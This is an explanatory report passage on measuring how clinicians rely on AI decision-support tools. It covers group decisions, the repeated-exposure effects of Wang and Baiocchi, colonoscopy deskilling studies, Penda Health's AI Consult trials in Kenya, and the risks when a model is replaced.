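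Suppose three doctors have each checked the AI on 20 different patients. If they pool their results, they have 60 cases from which to estimate its accuracy, and the typical error of their estimate falls from about 9 percentage points to 5 (for an AI that is right 80% of the time). But if one doctor describes a single dramatic failure and the other two lose confidence, the group is judging the AI on one case instead of 60. The members of the 2023 groups had all practised on the same eight defendants, so even if they all agreed that the AI was good, they had only eight cases as evidence.

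Measuring this spread would require recording each person's private opinion of the AI before and after the others speak. The nearest evidence comes from *Does More Advice Help?*, in which people who always saw a second opinion alongside the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. The second opinion made them more cautious about the AI in general but did not help them find its errors. When people could choose when to ask a peer, overreliance sometimes fell without a rise in underreliance, perhaps because they asked when they already had a reason to doubt the AI.

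Rank affects whose doubts influence a group's decision. In the experiment with seniors and juniors, about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. No AI recommended an option in that experiment, so the result concerns challenges to people. But a nurse who questions AI advice that the consultant has endorsed, or supports advice that the consultant has rejected, is also challenging the consultant and probably faces the same pressure. This pressure is most dangerous when the junior person has the decisive fact, for example that the AI's record of the patient's drugs is out of date.

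Senior members ignored an AI that raised objections, whereas the groups predicting reoffending let an AI break their ties. This may be because nobody in those groups had rank or expertise that others would defer to. If so, for a team with a confident leader, results from groups of strangers will overestimate the AI's influence and underestimate the leader's. An experiment could test this by having either the senior or the junior member present the AI's advice.

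### What a group study has to record

The measures used for one person can also be applied to a group's final answer, but this treats the group as a single decision-maker. An evaluator also needs to know how the members reached that answer, which requires collecting each member's private answer at three points: before anyone sees the advice, after they see it, and after the discussion. In a hypothetical case, three radiologists examine a scan that shows no fracture, and the AI wrongly reports one.

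| | Alone | After the AI's advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | No fracture | Fracture | Fracture |
| Radiologist B | No fracture | No fracture | Fracture |
| Radiologist C | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture |

Judged by the final answer alone, the group's decision would count as one case of overreliance. The full record shows that the AI changed A's mind and that colleagues changed B's. Better explanations from the AI might have helped A, but B had resisted the AI's advice before giving in to the group. If C is the head of department, the log of the discussion may show whether B was persuaded or deferred to C's rank.

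The diversity of people's first judgements can be measured across many such cases by how often everyone is wrong at once. Three independent people who are each wrong 30% of the time are all wrong in 2.7% of cases. In the earlier example where each person copies the AI half the time, this rises to 8.5%, although each person's accuracy stays the same. If everyone is wrong at once more often after seeing the advice, this is a sign that the AI is replacing separate errors with shared ones.

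Researchers can test whether people share private knowledge by giving each group member different facts and checking the transcript for them. Alsobay and colleagues also checked whether every member had added at least one new fact, which happened in 39% of groups without help and 61% of groups with GPT-4o. Their experiment shows why researchers should also compare the group's decision with the facts its members mentioned, since a group can share the right information and still ignore it.

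Answering privately first can itself improve decisions, so members of groups without AI should also have to do it. The evaluator can then compare each group's decision with a majority vote of its members' initial answers. For the three radiologists, a vote taken before they saw the advice would have been correct, by two to one.

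## How effects change with use and in real work

Most of the experiments described so far, with individuals or groups, lasted a single session, so they measured how people respond to a tool before regular use could change that response. Doctors who use a tool every day for a year may grow complacent and stop checking advice that is usually right, or tire of alerts and ignore even the correct ones. They may also learn when to rely on the tool and get more from it than they did at first. They may lose the skill to work without it, or gain skill from its corrections.

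### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that keep these changes apart. Each compares people who have used the tool for different lengths of time:

- The global effect compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it.
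- The habituation effect compares people who have always had it with people using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost it after long use with people who have never had it.

All the comparisons are between people working at the same time. If researchers compared the same doctors in January and June, they would also pick up six months of extra experience and any change in the patients. Suppose a hospital measures four groups of radiologists in June:

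| Use of the AI up to June | Accuracy in June |
|---|---|
| Never assisted | 70% |
| Assisted for the first time | 80% |
| Assisted since January | 76% |
| Assisted since January, help now withdrawn | 66% |

global effect = 76 − 70 = +6 points

immediate effect = 80 − 70 = +10 points

habituation effect = 76 − 80 = −4 points

skilling effect = 66 − 70 = −4 points

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session experiment would have found a gain of 10 points, but the hospital ends up with 6.

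Accuracy falls by 10 points when the help is withdrawn, from 76% to 66%, but only 4 of those points are lost skill, and the other 6 are the benefit the tool was providing. If the tool works for a share *a* of the time, the hospital's accuracy is on average 6*a* − 4(1 − *a*) points higher than if it had never bought the tool. This is positive as long as the tool works more than 40% of the time. On average accuracy alone, the benefit of a reliable tool would easily outweigh this loss of skill. The loss would matter more if the tool tended to fail in emergencies, or if the radiologists needed the lost skill to catch the AI's mistakes.

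The signs of the effects can help in deciding what to do. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, staff should practise with it before they use it on patients. If it helps at first but less over time, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training, or showing advice only when people benefit most from it. But the signs don't identify the cause. A habituation effect of −4 could mean that people accept too much advice or ignore too much, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. The reliance measures can also help, because complacency should lower relative self-reliance (RSR), while alert fatigue should lower relative AI reliance (RAIR).

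### Why randomising case by case can mislead

A simple way to test an AI tool is to toss a coin for each patient and show the doctor the tool's advice only if the coin lands heads. Every doctor then uses the tool for about half of their patients, so the trial has no doctors who always or never use it.

In the radiology example, suppose that using the tool for half the cases produces half the habituation and half the loss of skill. Accuracy is then 78% with the tool and 68% without it, so the trial shows a gain of 10 points when the true global effect is 6. The trial overstates the effect because the doctors have had less time to grow complacent, which raises accuracy on the assisted cases, and have lost some of their skill, which lowers it on the unassisted ones.

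The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi calculated it for three simple models of behaviour, none of which includes any loss of skill. If people gradually learn to tell good advice from bad, randomising by case understates the benefit, because they get less practice than they would in normal use. If people tire of alerts from an AI that is usually right, it overstates the benefit. The last model covers people who defer to the AI more and more, whether or not it is right. In a long trial with two possible answers per case, the error is then:

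error = −(1 − *p*) × (2*m* − 1) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of cases with advice, *m* is the AI's accuracy, and *b* is how much prolonged use raises the chance that a person agrees with the AI. If *p* is 0.5, *m* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 6 percentage points, because increased deference to an AI that is right 80% of the time corrects more errors than it causes.

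To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises people instead of cases. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. With three periods, there are six groups:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI |
| Never assisted | No AI | No AI | No AI |
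| Starts in period 2 | No AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in period 3 | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | No AI |

The four numbers in the radiology example come from four groups in period 3: those always assisted, never assisted, just starting assistance and just stopping it. An earlier set from period 2 shows how the effects develop.

Because each comparison uses only some of the participants, the design needs many of them. In simulations of growing deference, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising by case if habits changed a lot, and more than about 3,700 if they changed a little. Few hospitals could recruit that many doctors. A simpler option is to give the tool to a random half of the doctors, then switch half of each group in the final period. This would measure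 all four effects, though only once. Doctors also talk to each other about a tool, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest that randomising whole sites may be necessary.

In a review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, only 51 (18.6%) dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. It is therefore hard to know whether the results of most published trials would last.

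### Colonoscopy and the fear of lost skill

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

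This resembles a skilling effect of −6, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using the software. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also questions whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

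The study's figures give another reason to doubt that lost skill alone caused the decline. On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than before it was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill alone could explain this only if its effect outweighed the software's help. More simply, a change in workload or patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

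The software's apparent effect also depends on the comparison. Detection with the software was 2.9 points higher than in unassisted examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software because the doctors in their control groups had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

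van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. This is safe only if they can still cope when the software fails or misleads them, so the letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its own study as "hypothesis-generating".

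*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without the AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

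| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the first group's improvement with the AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the average of about 17 months between their first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

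Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. When the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Detection may drop while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it. That would be a change of habit rather than a lasting loss of ability, but it would still matter to patients examined on the days without AI.

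AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with such software later performed better colonoscopies. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check their notes. The first version worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

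Making the tool automatic solved one problem but risked causing alert fatigue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an early test, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another. The model also gave red alerts for so many missing details in patients' histories that Penda had to make it more lenient.

Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, Nairobi County and the model's maker, OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The difference grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Over the study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign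 that clinicians improved their own practice, but clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool. Withdrawing the tool from some clinicians would have helped to separate these explanations.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the randomised trial that Ranji cited in the debate about autonomous AI, tested the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, because officers who switched between the two could have carried over what they learned. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups drew very different shares of their patients from each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to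 8% higher.

The officers with AI wrote better notes, but the trial found no improvement in how they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs or managed high blood pressure. This is a reason for caution about the earlier study, which counted errors from notes, because a tool that checks notes may improve the notes more than the care.

Treatment failure was rare, so the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. It would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Many officers in the control group had probably also used the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in 2024. If they had learned anything lasting from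 it, the comparison would understate the tool's overall effect.

Some of the benefit may have been lost because officers often did not fully follow the advice in red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. In these clinics, underreliance seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance.

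### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

A four-week emergency-department study, summarised by Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, shows declining use more clearly. It covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance four hours later.

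The fall in use over four weeks and the fall within a shift may have different causes. The fall over four weeks could be habituation, as the novelty wore off or doctors found the tool unhelpful. Yesil attributes the fall within a shift to fatigue, but doctors may also be busier later in a shift, or be seeing patients they have already assessed. Doctors used the tool selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

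Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Differences in staff or patients between the units could have hidden a benefit. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that the tool has cut waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes at the Rambam hospital in Haifa. The two-unit comparison is better evidence, and it does not support a gain of that size.

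Low use shrinks a tool's average benefit. If a tool raised accuracy by 10 points whenever someone opened it, the average gain would be 6.8 points at 68% use and 3 points at 30%. The loss would be smaller if doctors still opened it for the cases where it helped most. An evaluator should therefore record which cases people use a tool for, as well as how often they use it. A laboratory experiment that shows everyone the advice cannot measure either.

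### How far laboratory results carry over

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance used novices, and seven used a simulated AI, meaning the researchers supplied its answers. Common topics were education, business and leisure.

Novices differ from professionals in ways that affect study results. They often lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer, like the non-experts in the skin disease study. Professionals also have habits, colleagues and legal duties that influence whether they follow advice. The physician trials on written cases recruited professionals, but they too measured brief use.

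Simulating an AI lets researchers decide when its advice is wrong, which helps them measure how people respond. But invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, and they are usually more frequent. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a participant can expect six errors in twenty cases. A doctor whose AI is right 98% of the time can expect one error in fifty cases, and may have stopped looking for errors by the time it appears.

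The size of an effect in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in a hospital. The mechanisms the experiments reveal are more likely to carry over, particularly when they follow from the information people have. For example, neither a student nor a surgeon can tell from a single accuracy figure which advice is wrong. Findings about effort and attention are less likely to carry over, because people in an experiment have little else to do.

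### Simulations, silent trials and live trials

In a simulation, people work on realistic but artificial cases. In a silent trial, the AI analyses real cases as they arrive, but nobody involved in the decision sees its output. In a live trial, people receive the AI's advice and researchers track what happens.

| | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How people respond to errors that researchers plant, including rare and dangerous ones | Whether people use the tool in daily work, and what happens to real patients |
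| Silent trial | How accurate the AI is on local cases, how many alerts it would give, and how often it disagrees with staff | How anyone responds to the advice |
| Live trial | Whether people use the tool, and whether decisions and outcomes improve | How people respond to errors too rare to occur during the trial |

Silent trials can keep a hospital from buying the wrong tool. They would reveal the flaws in a program like the sepsis detector described earlier before anyone relied on it. They also provide the separate answers from staff and the AI that an evaluator needs to estimate the rational benchmark.

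Silent recording is also useful during a live trial. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the AI can keep recording its recommendations in cases where people aren't shown them. Researchers can then compare how often people agree with the AI when they see its advice and when they don't.

Only a live trial can measure the four effects in real work, and it must last long enough for habits to form. Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so a hospital also needs simulations to test whether its staff would catch such errors. Ideally, it would repeat the simulations after staff have used the system for months.

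### When the model is replaced

Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial. They acknowledge that large language models do not fit this assumption, since their output depends on what each user types and can change as information about that user accumulates. Suppliers also replace the models. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that Penda could easily switch models, and models stronger than GPT-4o were not yet available during their study. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the later randomised trial also used GPT-4o, and the trial's results appeared about a year after the last patient enrolled.

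A trial result is specific to the model, screen design and group of users tested. When the model is replaced, what users learned about the old one may no longer hold. Suppose an AI is right about 40 of every 100 scans of patients with metal implants, while radiologists alone are right about 75. The radiologists sensibly learn to ignore it on those scans. If a new version gets 90 right but they still ignore it, they will get 15 fewer scans right per 100 than if they followed it.

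The reverse is more dangerous, where a new model could make fewer errors overall but make them in cases where staff have learned to trust the old one. Suppose the old model makes 10 errors in 100 cases. The new one corrects seven of these but makes five new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Five of its eight errors are now in cases the old model got right, where experienced users may no longer be looking for mistakes.

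Some findings are likely to hold even after the model is replaced. If doctors stop opening a tool late in a shift because it takes too many clicks, a more accurate model with the same screen will probably not bring them back. In the Kenyan trial, experts approved of most of the red alerts that officers did not fully follow, so better advice alone would not have made officers follow them. A better model might still have caught errors that GPT-4o missed.

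An evaluator can assess an update without repeating the whole trial. Running the old and new models on the same stored cases with known answers would show which errors have disappeared and which are new. If the new errors are few and minor, a brief live check of use and overrides may be enough. If they are serious or occur where staff rarely check, staff need to learn about them first, and a simulation that includes those errors can test whether staff catch them. For a language model that changes with each user, stored cases show only some of the effects of an update, so the hospital also has to keep monitoring decisions afterwards.
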